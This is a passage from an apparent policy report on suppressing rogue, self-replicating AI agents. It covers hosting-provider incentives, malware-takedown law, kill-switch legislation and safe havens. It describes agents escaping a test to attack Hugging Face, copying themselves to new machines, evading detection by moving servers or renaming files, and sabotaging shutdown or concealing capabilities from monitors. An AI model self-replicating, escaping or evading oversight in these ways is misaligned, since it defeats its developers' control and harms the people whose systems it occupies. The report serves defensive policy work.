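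There is too little evidence to say how large any of these effects would be. In late 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. Researchers could measure the effects by having supervised agents try to get accounts at a varied group of consenting services. Each service would switch on a new check on a randomly chosen date, and the researchers would record how many accounts the agents got and how long each one took. If the check stops agents, they should get almost no new accounts, including accounts borrowed or taken over from volunteers. If it only slows them, they would still get accounts but need more time or money. A rise in new accounts at services without the check would mean that the agents had moved to those services.

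Traceability needs a separate test. The researchers could give investigators a sample of the accounts and measure how often, and how quickly, they identified the team running the agents. Reaching a volunteer who had lent their name would count as a failure unless it led them to the team. A good result would still overstate the benefit somewhat, because a rogue population has no team to find. Investigators would need to find other copies instead, so the test should also count how many of the remaining accounts they could find from the first one.

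## Whether infrastructure providers would look for rogue customers

Infrastructure providers can cut off only the rogue agents they find. The company renting a machine to an agent may be in the best position to notice it, but the company would have to pay for the search and would lose the agent's fees, while most of the benefit would go to others. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to do too little about it unless they have another reason to act.

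### What a search costs and who benefits

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, one of them a rogue agent, and a thorough review costs $20 per customer. The firm spends $200,000 to find the agent, then gives up perhaps $10,000 in profit by closing its account. If the agent would have done $1 million of damage to other people, the review is worthwhile for society but not for the firm. In general, a review pays for itself only if

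q × (L − F) > c

where q is the share of customers that are rogue, L is what a rogue customer costs the firm if it stays, F is the profit it brings, and c is the cost of reviewing one customer. Ordinary criminals often make L large. A rogue agent that pays promptly and causes no complaints brings L close to zero, and the firm would then lose money by finding it even if the review were free.

| What normally makes a firm act | Effect of an agent that pays on time and causes no complaints |
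|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | None |
| Stolen cards, because the bank takes the payment back | None, if the agent earned the money |
| Attack traffic that slows other customers | Little, since running a model mostly uses the chips the agent has paid for |
| Blocklisting, when other networks refuse traffic from the firm's addresses | None until somebody traces harm to an address |
| Reputation | Weak, and announcing a discovery might itself bring bad publicity |
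| Insurance | None without a claim, unless the insurer demands searches in advance |
| Legal liability | May discourage searching, because a firm that finds the agent can no longer say it didn't know |

An agent can do a lot of harm without its hosting provider hearing about it. Someone it defrauds will probably complain to their bank, which may not know where the agent runs.

### Where infected machines were

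*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) examines a similar problem, how home and small-business internet providers deal with customers whose machines are infected. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. Even if only 1 per cent of its customers had an infected machine, about 39,000 of those would not have been contacted in a given month.

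The researchers used a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to receive junk email, to see where infected machines were. From 2005 to 2008 it logged about 138 million internet addresses. Infected machines sent most spam at the time, so the addresses are a rough guide to their location. Of at least 4,000 internet providers worldwide, ten accounted for around 30 per cent of the addresses and fifty for more than half. A campaign against agents on hijacked home computers might therefore reach a large share of them with the help of a few dozen companies.

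Infrastructure providers might not all try equally hard to find rogue customers. In a study of internet providers by Van Eeten and colleagues, the number of infected machines differed by a factor of a hundred or more among providers of similar size, and by at least tenfold even within Germany or the United States. Thirty-four providers were among the fifty with the most infected machines in all four years studied. Larger providers had slightly fewer infected machines per customer, contrary to the belief that they could be careless because they were too big to block. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that providers have considerable freedom to decide how much they do about infections.

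Concentration helps less against agents that rent machines, because a rogue agent could choose a host for its tolerance of malware. People don't choose their home internet provider for that reason.

### What happens after a notice

Researchers have also tested whether reporting an infection to the people responsible for the infected system gets it removed, though with hijacked websites rather than AI agents. In autumn 2011, Vasek and Moore sent notices about sites that were distributing malware (*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, 2012). After one day, 32 per cent of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those that received none. Notices with little detail had about the same effect as no notice.

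Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, randomly divided 486 infected sites into groups. They sent no notices for about half of the sites. For each of the others, they notified the hosting company and the site's owner, using one of three senders: an unknown individual, a university, or StopBadware, an established anti-malware organisation. The choice of sender made no significant difference to cleanup.

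| Experiment | Clean after 16 days, with a detailed notice | Clean after 16 days, without | Removal rate per day, with | Removal rate per day, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | 62% | 45% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| December 2014 | 65–81% | 35% | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03 |
| January 2015 | 44–49% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The last two columns give the results as constant daily rates for comparison with the growth model. A population that doubles weekly has a copying rate of about 0.10 a day, so only the rate for the best group, which had just 20 sites, would have kept pace. Even then, somebody would have had to report every copy.

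The real clean-up was also uneven. Among notified sites that became clean, the median clean-up time was between one and a half and four days, but many other sites were still infected after 16 days. Çetin and colleagues attribute the worse results in January to a change in the malware that made it harder to identify and remove. A rogue agent could also make a host's checks harder.

A larger study, *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016), followed 760,935 website hijackings that Google identified in 2014 and 2015. It found that directly contacting the people who ran a site raised the likelihood of clean-up by over 50 per cent and shortened infections by at least 62 per cent. Those people usually wanted their site back. A machine rented by a rogue agent has no innocent tenant to contact, but its host can close the account, which is easier than repairing a website.

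### Why hosts leave problems alone

For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies. Most said they acted quickly on phishing, malware or illegal content. But they charged too little to spend long on each case, and one described having a "bajillion" tickets a day. They monitored their machines mainly to keep the service running, so they often didn't notice a compromised customer who disrupted nothing. A few did more on principle, including one who didn't want the company's machines attacking others.

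The best evidence on what changes a reluctant host's behaviour comes from the records of a hosting company known for tolerating abuse, which Dutch investigators copied in a 2020 police raid. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) found 1.3 million abuse reports from the previous nine years and could link only 2.6 per cent of them to a message from the company to a customer. The company passed on 3.9 per cent of reports in the category that included port scanning, in which a program probes machines for a way in, and 8.6 per cent of those about malware, phishing and password guessing. A rogue agent that spreads by hacking would probably cause many reports of these kinds.

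The company responded much more often when ignoring a report could hurt its business. Spamhaus runs blocklists that many email systems use, and its listings led the company to notify customers in 60 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the type of abuse. When the Dutch government pressed hosts about child sexual abuse material, the company's notification rate for such reports rose to 85 per cent. But it was slow to terminate customers, and kept one that drew more than 18,000 reports. Bijmans and colleagues found four terminations, all for attacks that flooded networks with traffic and also threatened the company's own connection.

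These results fit those of the experiment on senders. StopBadware was well respected, but its notices carried no obvious penalty, whereas Spamhaus could stop a host's customers from sending email. A notice probably needs good evidence to persuade a willing host, and the threat of a penalty to get an unwilling host to act.

### Four kinds of provider

The studies above cover web hosts and internet access providers, so the comparison below is mostly reasoning from incentives.

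| Provider | Main reason to look | Main reason not to | Chance of finding a quiet agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | A scandal could cost it business and government customers | One small account hardly affects its profits | Moderate, if it can automate the search |
| Small GPU-rental firm | An unpaid bill for expensive chips hurts | An agent renting two H100s pays $44,000 to $70,000 a year | Low |
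| AI company serving API-dependent agents | It can read the agent's requests, and harm done with its model reflects on it | Customers may object to close monitoring | Highest |
| Host that sells tolerance of abuse | Police action or the loss of its own connection | Tolerance is what its customers pay for | Close to none |

Small firms may also respond more slowly to abuse reports. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a mass notification to 1,545 contacts about malicious files. It suggests that a few hosts with many files may have acted immediately, while a larger number of hosts with fewer files took longer.

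AI companies already look for misuse, as Anthropic did with the hacking campaign that used Claude Code. But a rogue agent that used the same model to write advertising copy would be much harder for the company to notice.

Resellers weaken all of these incentives because they rent machines from one company and rent them out to someone else. A notice may then have to pass through two or three firms, each of which can say the customer is another firm's.

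### What the law requires

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, hosts, including cloud companies, must let people report illegal content and must decide on those reports. A host is generally not liable for a customer's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. It must also tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But governments may not impose a general duty to monitor customers, and, as Bijmans and colleagues point out, a host can evaluate a report and decide to do nothing.

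No general federal rule in the United States requires a host to remove a malicious program when notified about it. Copyright law protects hosts that take down infringing material on request, and another law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they know about. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from many lawsuits over what customers post. A host that knowingly helps a criminal can still face prosecution.

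These rules assume that the customer is a person or an organization. The European Act defines a user of a service as a natural or legal person, and a rogue agent is neither. It is unclear whether a host would keep its usual protection when serving one. If the agent does lawful work, there may also be no illegal content to report.

Newer reporting rules in California and the EU apply to AI developers and don't require cloud companies to search for rogue customers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

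The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by requiring major developers to keep the ability to block suspicious accounts and stop their models, and to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* adds that developers would have to report any loss of control, and that non-compliance would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

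The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their company at least $500 million a year. It could help against API-dependent agents that use the biggest models, but it would not cover a small firm that rents chips to a self-hosted agent. A company could also have the required ability to block accounts but never look for ones it should block.

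### Ways to make providers look

Any remedy has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful customers. A firm with 10,000 customers, one of them a rogue agent, would flag about 100 lawful customers and would probably flag the agent too. How much these mistakes matter depends on what the firm does to the customers it flags.

Liability would make the firm pay for harm it failed to prevent. In the earlier example, a review becomes worthwhile when it saves the firm more than $210,000. If victims had only a one in ten chance of tracing the harm to the firm, damages would have to exceed $2.1 million for the review to be worthwhile. Firms facing damages that large might close all 100 accounts without investigating. Penalties for ignoring a detailed notice would be easier to apply, but they would give firms no reason to look for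 an agent nobody has reported.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill, targets the operators and developers of AI agents rather than infrastructure providers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. A rogue agent has no operator, so only its developer could be liable under the bill.

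Required standards may also lead companies to do the minimum and stop competing on safety, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). This worry is reasonable for AI companies, which already do some monitoring, but less so for rental firms that do almost none.

A safe harbour would protect firms that report a suspicion in good faith from legal action by the customer and from punishment for having hosted the agent, which would remove one reason not to look. Mistakenly reporting a customer also does less damage than mistakenly closing their account, though investigators would have to sort through 100 innocent customers' details to find one agent.

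Shared blocklists let every firm use what one firm discovers, but they also spread that firm's mistakes. A wrongly listed start-up could lose access to every large supplier of chips on the same day. Spamhaus puts pressure on hosts partly by blocking innocent customers along with guilty ones. When Spamhaus listed all of the Dutch company's addresses in 2011, the company told the customer responsible that "thousands of people can't email because of you". The company sometimes helped customers get round a listing by sending their email through other addresses.

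Bounties could make searching profitable even when the agent is a well-behaved customer. A reward above $210,000 would cover the firm's costs in the example and still be much less than the harm prevented. Paying only for confirmed agents would discourage careless accusations, though somebody would have to check each claim. Large rewards might also tempt people to release agents and then collect the bounty for finding them. For quiet agents, a safe harbour combined with modest bounties looks more promising than liability, because it rewards a firm for finding an agent it could otherwise ignore.

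### Figures that would settle it

Providers could publish how many malicious accounts they close and how many of those they found before anyone complained. If nearly all closures follow complaints, providers are unlikely to find a rogue agent that nobody complains about.

Researchers could also use test rentals, like those for measuring how many suppliers refuse an agent, to see whether firms find agents they have already accepted. They would keep supervised agents running as paying customers, with the agreement of each firm's managers but without telling the staff who look for abuse. The agents would do harmless work that resembles what a rogue agent might do. The researchers would record how many agents each firm found and how long it took, then report the rest to the firm in detail and time its response. They would also need to know how many lawful customers the firm wrongly cut off during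 the test.

Voluntary effort might be enough if the firms controlling nearly all rentable computing power closed at least half of the test accounts within a week, without being notified and with few mistakes. That rate would roughly offset the growth of a population that doubles weekly. If firms missed the agents but closed accounts within a day of being notified, governments would do better to pay for outside investigators. If accounts stayed open for weeks after a detailed notice, the case for a legal duty to act would be strong.

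## Who may lawfully remove rogue software from other people's machines

A cloud company can delete a rogue agent from its own servers without asking a court, but defenders who broke into a hijacked home computer to delete one would ordinarily commit an offence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and cause damage, or to damage one deliberately by sending it a program or command. Damage includes any impairment of the machine's data or programs, and the Act has no general exception for good motives. A security researcher who works out how to make malware delete itself from thousands of computers therefore usually can't legally send the command.

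A clean-up can be lawful if the owner of the machine agrees to it or if a legal power authorises the police to act. Consent is simpler, but it can rarely be obtained from every owner. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, describes an early American attempt, against the Coreflood botnet in 2011. The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected machines, and the providers warned their customers and offered them tools. The number of infected machines in the country fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. A similar drop would be a good result if the aim were to suppress rogue agents, but it would fall far short of eradicating them.

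### The American route

Before 2016, an American magistrate judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, which it considered impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure solved this problem. DWW's *US amended Rule 41 now in force* gives the text of the new paragraph, (b)(6), which lets one judge authorise remote searches inside and outside the district in two situations:

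- (A) Someone has used technology to conceal where the machine or information is.
- (B) Investigators are looking into a violation of the Act's computer-damage provisions, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

The FBI uses the second situation to remove malware, as follows:

1. An agent swears a statement showing probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime or something used in one. The agent doesn't have to show that this is more likely than not.
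2. The application describes the machines and what the government wants to seize from them. The US Constitution requires a particular description of both.
3. A magistrate judge in any district where related activity may have occurred decides, after hearing only the government's side. The agent can swear the statement by telephone.
4. Officers normally have 14 days to act. Judges often let them work day and night, because nobody knows when an infected machine will connect.
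5. Officers make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, for example by email, through internet providers or on the FBI's website. A judge can delay this notice, generally for up to 30 days, if it would endanger the operation.

Deleting malware in this way legally counts as seizing it. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, from December 2023, argues that a router becomes an instrument of crime when hackers use it to attack others, so the government can seize the router even if its owner is innocent. The affidavit relies on a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allowed police to search the premises of people they didn't suspect.

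### What the FBI has removed

| Operation | American machines | What the FBI could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of email servers | Copy and delete one group's web shells | It did not repair the flaws in Exchange or remove other malware |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023–24 | Hundreds of home and small-office routers | Delete the malware and block its return | No reading of owners' content; a restart undid the blocking |
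| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Tell the malware to delete itself | No reading of owners' content or changes to other files |

A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Hackers left them on thousands of servers in early 2021 after exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program. The Justice Department (2021) said many owners had removed the scripts but hundreds remained at the end of March. The FBI sent a command through each remaining script to make the server delete it.

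Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, used a botnet of old routers to disguise where its attacks came from. To find these routers, the FBI asked permission to send the botnet's own commands, which an uninfected router would not answer, and to delay notifying owners for up to 60 days. The Justice Department warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that a router could become infected again if its owner restarted it without taking precautions similar to the FBI's. Edgar points out that the FBI cleaned only American routers, although the botnet was worldwide.

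PlugX is malware that steals files and spreads through USB sticks. French police took control of a server that could send it commands, and the FBI used the server to send PlugX a command to delete itself. The Justice Department obtained nine successive warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The operation cleaned an average of 33 machines a day. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant, an agent reported "a consistent rate of disinfection" and said that numerous computers were probably still infected, so the operation probably ended before every machine was clean. Infected USB sticks could also have held dormant copies, since the command could reach only computers that were online.

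In all three cases, the FBI used the malware's own controls. In 2024 it did the same to a Chinese company's botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* reports that someone tried to stop that operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed. Even machines infected with Kelihos, which passed instructions to one another, accepted false routing information that led them to contact only an FBI server.

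A rogue agent might have no such command to exploit, in which case the FBI might have to break into each machine through a security flaw to remove the agent. The committee that drafted the 2016 amendment expected investigators to install software remotely, but the FBI told the judge in the Volt Typhoon case that it wanted to take only less invasive steps. Breaking in would be riskier for owners and harder to test beforehand.

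These operations were also slow to start. The FBI removed the web shells about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, by which time a population doubling weekly would have grown 64-fold. More than six months passed between the first public warning about Volt Typhoon and the first router warrant. A French security company discovered the PlugX server in September 2023, according to Courthouse News, and the first American warrant came about eleven months later. Courts probably caused little of this delay, since a judge can approve a warrant quickly. Investigators also had to find the infected machines and test that their commands would do no harm.

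### Emotet

Emotet spread through spam email and installed other malware, including ransomware, on the computers it infected. Some American local governments spent up to $1 million cleaning up after a single incident, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. An infected computer tried to contact a list of servers about every fifteen minutes. Most of these were web servers that had been hacked, apparently without their owners' knowledge, and that passed messages to other servers the criminals rented.

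In January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of the Emotet malware network. Eurojust and Europol, the European Union's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, coordinated the work, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Police gained access to servers in their own countries. SC Media reported that the security company Team Cymru helped block servers that the authorities could not legally seize.

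A foreign police force then replaced the file that infected computers downloaded as an update. The new file changed Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the computers connected to police servers instead of the criminals'. The file did not remove ransomware or other programs that Emotet had already installed.

In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, the FBI agent Newman (2021) reports that police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them apparently in the United States. By 19 February, a few weeks into the operation, only about 2,000 American computers had received the new file, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. Three warrants had already expired, so Newman asked for another. The FBI had not replaced the file itself, but he wanted a warrant "out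 of an abundance of caution" in case a court considered the operation a joint one. The law was apparently unclear about what foreign police could do to machines in America without an American warrant.

On 25 April another module uninstalled Emotet from the computers it had reached. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) attributes the module to Germany's federal criminal police. In November, about ten months after the takedown, security researchers found another piece of malware, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet, although a researcher at the security company Proofpoint had said in January that "this really could be the end" of it.

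The police had seized the servers and cleaned many computers, but somebody still had the code and the means to distribute it. In the growth model, this counts as a new release rather than a recovery by surviving copies.

### Court orders obtained by companies

Companies can't get search warrants, but they can sue botnet operators and ask courts to make other companies hand over internet domains or disconnect servers. Microsoft has often done this without knowing the operators' names. According to the Congressional Research Service, Microsoft's 2020 order against TrickBot relied on computer-fraud law, intellectual property law and claims for civil wrongs. Such orders can cut infected computers off from their controllers, but they don't normally let Microsoft enter those computers and delete anything. TrickBot was still working well enough a year later to help rebuild Emotet, another botnet.

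A private seizure can also harm bystanders. In 2014 Microsoft took over more than twenty domains from No-IP, a company that provides web addresses for computers whose internet addresses change. Criminals had been using the service, but the seizure also knocked many lawful customers offline.

Civil orders would work best against agents that rely on a few domains or hosts. They might also help with stolen weights, because the developer could ask a court to make hosting companies delete its property, though how far copyright protects weights is unsettled. The developer of an open-weight model would have a weaker claim, since the licence usually lets people copy the weights. Courts allow suits against unidentified people, but they may not allow one if no person is behind the agents.

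### Powers in other countries

Dutch law is more explicit than American law about hacking by the police. Since 2019, it has let police investigating serious crimes break into a computer and make data on it inaccessible, with an investigating judge's permission. These powers suit malware removal fairly well, but police can use them only if they suspect a crime.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to make harmful unauthorised changes to it. The Police Act 1997 lets senior officers authorise interference with property when it is necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and proportionate to that aim. It is unclear how easily police could use these powers for a mass clean-up, because Parliament did not write them with thousands of innocent computer owners in mind.

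In 2025, Japan passed a law that lets police, and in some cases the armed forces, access and disable computers involved in serious cyberattacks, normally with an independent body's prior approval. This power depends more on the danger than on identifying a criminal, so it would be easier to use against software that nobody controls.

Countries can also combine their legal powers to remove malware, as they did against PlugX. Operations in ten countries sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses under an agreed legal framework, according to Sekoia, the French company that had found the command server (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*). Infected machines in a country that refused to take part would stay infected.

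### Applying these powers to rogue agents

What American defenders could lawfully do would depend on where a copy was running.

| Where the copy is | Who could remove it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked computer | The owner, or the FBI with a warrant | Identifying a crime if no person released the agent |
| A rented server | The hosting company | Few, once the company has decided to act |
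| A computer whose owner runs it willingly | The owner, or police if it is connected to a crime | There may be no crime |
| A lawful download of an open-weight model | The owner | The government has no grounds to seize it |

Investigators can get a Rule 41 warrant without a defendant, as the FBI did in the Volt Typhoon case, where it had little prospect of putting the hackers on trial. But they must be investigating a crime. The main computer-damage offence applies to someone who knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage. A person who released a rogue agent to attack computers could be guilty of this offence, even if they had since lost control of the agent. If the agent escaped by accident, perhaps nobody had the necessary intent.

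An opinion article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), observes that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. That is a reasonable complaint about accountability, but the lack of a human offender also leaves a gap in the power to clean up. Early in an outbreak, investigators could truthfully tell a judge that they suspected a person, but this would become harder as they gathered evidence that nobody was in charge. Congress could close the gap by extending the rule to damage from software that no person controls.

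Agents might also change between the warrant and the removal. The PlugX warrant identified infected machines by their contact with one server address written into the malware, and the FBI identified the web shells by their file paths. An agent could move to a new server or rename its files within minutes. Investigators could instead describe agents by their behaviour, such as running a certain set of instructions and copying themselves without permission. That description would still apply after an agent renamed its files, but if it were too broad, it might not meet the constitutional requirement that warrants be particular.

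Growth in the number of copies would be less of a legal problem. The PlugX warrants covered every American computer infected with that version, including ones the FBI had not yet found, so they would also have covered new copies of it. Keeping the removals secret would be a bigger problem. The FBI delayed notice in the router and PlugX cases because notice might have led hackers to alter the malware. Agents that communicate could notice the first removals and warn the others.

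Rule 41(b)(6)(B) also fits rented machines poorly, because it requires damaged computers and a server that an agent rents is not necessarily damaged. The hosting company can usually end the rental under its own terms, and police can get an ordinary warrant if they know where the server is and can connect it to a crime. If the agent has used technology to hide its location, police might be able to use provision (A) of the rule, which doesn't require damage. A computer whose owner willingly runs the agent is a harder case, because the owner might refuse to delete the agent and police would need evidence of a connection to a crime.

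Police also could not seize a copy of a model's weights merely because a rogue agent elsewhere used the same model. If someone downloaded Qwen's weights for lawful work, that copy is neither evidence nor an instrument of the agent's crime. On a hijacked computer, the agent might be using weights the owner had already downloaded, in which case officers could remove the agent's instructions and leave the weights.

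### Orders to switch a model off

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill introduced in July 2026, would give the government power over AI companies but not over everyone's computers. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
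- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The order could require anything from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down completely. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If no answer came within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports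 fines of up to $2 million a day for companies that fail to maintain the required controls.

An order like this would not authorise anyone to enter a hijacked computer or delete weights that had already escaped. After an escape, the company would have to preserve its own copy for investigators while the copies elsewhere kept running.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that another event like the Hugging Face attack would apparently not trigger the emergency power. A government lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But it would be safer to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency. In August, Lieu, the bill's main sponsor, said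 that Congress needed to pass it that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

The government has already used another law to similar effect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. An order to one company can therefore stop a hosted model quickly, but it can also cut off many lawful users along with the intended targets.

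### The objection from civil liberties

Edgar, who has worked on privacy in government and for the American Civil Liberties Union, accepts that the FBI's operations were useful and apparently did no harm, but he objects to the legal theory behind them. Search warrants are for investigating crime, but the FBI used them to repair the computers of people it did not suspect, mostly without telling them first. He quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who said after the Exchange operation that the government had "crossed a Rubicon".

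If the government can delete any code it believes is connected to a crime, Edgar asks, what would stop it from deleting file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress banned it? A single judge would decide whether to issue the warrant, based on probable cause and after hearing only from prosecutors. Edgar compares such warrants to the general warrants of colonial times, which the US Constitution prohibits.

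The Justice Department replies that judges supervise the process. In a document that Privacy International (2020) obtained in a lawsuit, it described the 2016 amendment as creating "a court-supervised framework" for investigating sophisticated internet crime. The warrants also specified the malware, prohibited the FBI from collecting people's content and required it to try to notify them. Leaving the machines infected would not have protected their owners' privacy, since hackers already had access.

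This is a good defence of the operations so far, but rogue agents would make Edgar's concern more serious. The owner of a hacked server has no lawful use for a web shell, but a business may depend on an agent that runs the same model and much of the same software as a rogue one. Officials who defined "rogue" too broadly could delete lawful programs from many private computers before anyone could object.

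Edgar wants Congress to pass a law specifically for removing malware when voluntary methods have failed. The law would cover devices hijacked from innocent owners and bar officers from interfering with a device's legitimate functions or copying other data. Courts could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report the results and any mistakes.

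Such a law could help eradicate rogue agents as well as protect owners, because Congress could base it on the hijacking of a device without requiring proof of a human crime. It would not apply to people who ran agents willingly. Fuller review might take too long if the population were growing fast, so Congress could let officers begin with one judge's approval and require a closer examination within days. If the audits recorded how many machines each operation cleaned and how many were reinfected, defenders could also use them to estimate the removal rate.

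## Whether uncooperative states would shelter them

Police with a warrant can remove rogue agents from computers in their own country, but the agents can copy themselves to any country with suitable machines. If one government chose not to remove the agents on its territory, they could keep sending copies everywhere else. No government is known to have faced this choice, so the evidence comes from how states have treated cybercriminals, an American crisis exercise, and recent talks between the United States and China.

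### Why a state might not act

Some states would be unable to act because they have few trained investigators or little influence over the companies that run their networks. These states would probably join a shared effort like the PlugX clean-up.

Other states could act against rogue agents but would not want to help a rival. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of the ransomware group REvil after an American request. It could evidently find such people when the government wanted it to. This cooperation largely stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

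A state might also want the agents for itself, like the few countries in Ånestrand's scenario that welcome the extra labour. It could not command them, since agents under a state's control would not be rogue. But it could give them hardware in return for a share of their earnings, or let them attack its enemies. The agents might later turn on the state, however.

It could be hard to tell from abroad which of these explanations was true, because a government that wanted to keep the agents might claim it lacked the means to remove them. One way to find out would be to offer it the means and see whether it used them.

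### Asking another country for help

The main treaty for cross-border requests is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan, but not Russia or China. A request for stored data usually works as follows:

1. Investigators ask the other country's contact point, which must be available day and night, to have a company preserve the data. The company keeps it for at least 60 days.
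2. Prosecutors send a formal request describing the crime and the data they want.
3. The other government checks the request against its own law. It may refuse if it thinks that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.
4. A court or prosecutor there orders the company to hand over the data, and the government passes it on.

The first step can be quick, but the others are slow. In 2014 the treaty's oversight committee found that requests normally took 6 to 24 months. A 2022 protocol sets shorter deadlines for countries that ratify it, but it still gives the foreign authorities 45 days to serve an order on a company, and the company another 20 days to identify a customer. By comparison, an agent in the Palisade test copied itself to a new machine in under an hour.

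The procedure is also meant for gathering evidence, so it begins by making a company keep the files that defenders want deleted. Police can often avoid the procedure if the foreign company will close the account itself. The treaty matters more when the company refuses and its government has to decide whether to compel it.

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, could eventually include countries that stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. About 70 countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and few countries had ratified it by early 2026. The UN's earlier convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took almost three years to come into force. Human rights groups object that governments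 could use the new treaty to pursue critics abroad. The treaty lets a state refuse requests that it thinks would harm its security, so it would do little to force an unwilling government to act.

### What sanctions did to three hosting firms

Governments can pressure a haven by punishing companies that operate there. In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned three Russian firms that rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints about them. Sanctions freeze whatever a firm owns in the countries that impose them and bar people there from doing business with it.

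| Firm | Sanctions in 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | February, by the United States, Britain and Australia | Dutch police took 127 servers in Amsterdam offline within days |
| Aeza | July, by the United States | It began moving its internet addresses to another company's network about three weeks later |
| Media Land | November, by the United States, Britain and Australia | Its machines in Russia remained out of those countries' reach |

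Zservers lost equipment around the time it was sanctioned, but only because some of its servers were in the Netherlands. Aeza adapted by moving its addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. It took about three weeks to start the move, and the US Treasury did not sanction Hypercore until November, four months later.

In April 2025, Russian authorities arrested some of the leaders of the hosting company Aeza on suspicion of hosting an online drug market that served Russians. The government apparently objected more to crime that hurt its own people than to crime that hurt foreigners. A state might likewise act against rogue agents mainly when they hurt its own people.

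Firms like these mostly rent out ordinary servers, which are poorly suited to running a large model, but agents could use them to store dormant copies or pass messages. Sanctions would probably hurt a host more if it needed AI chips, because it would have to keep buying them from abroad.

### How many agents a haven could house

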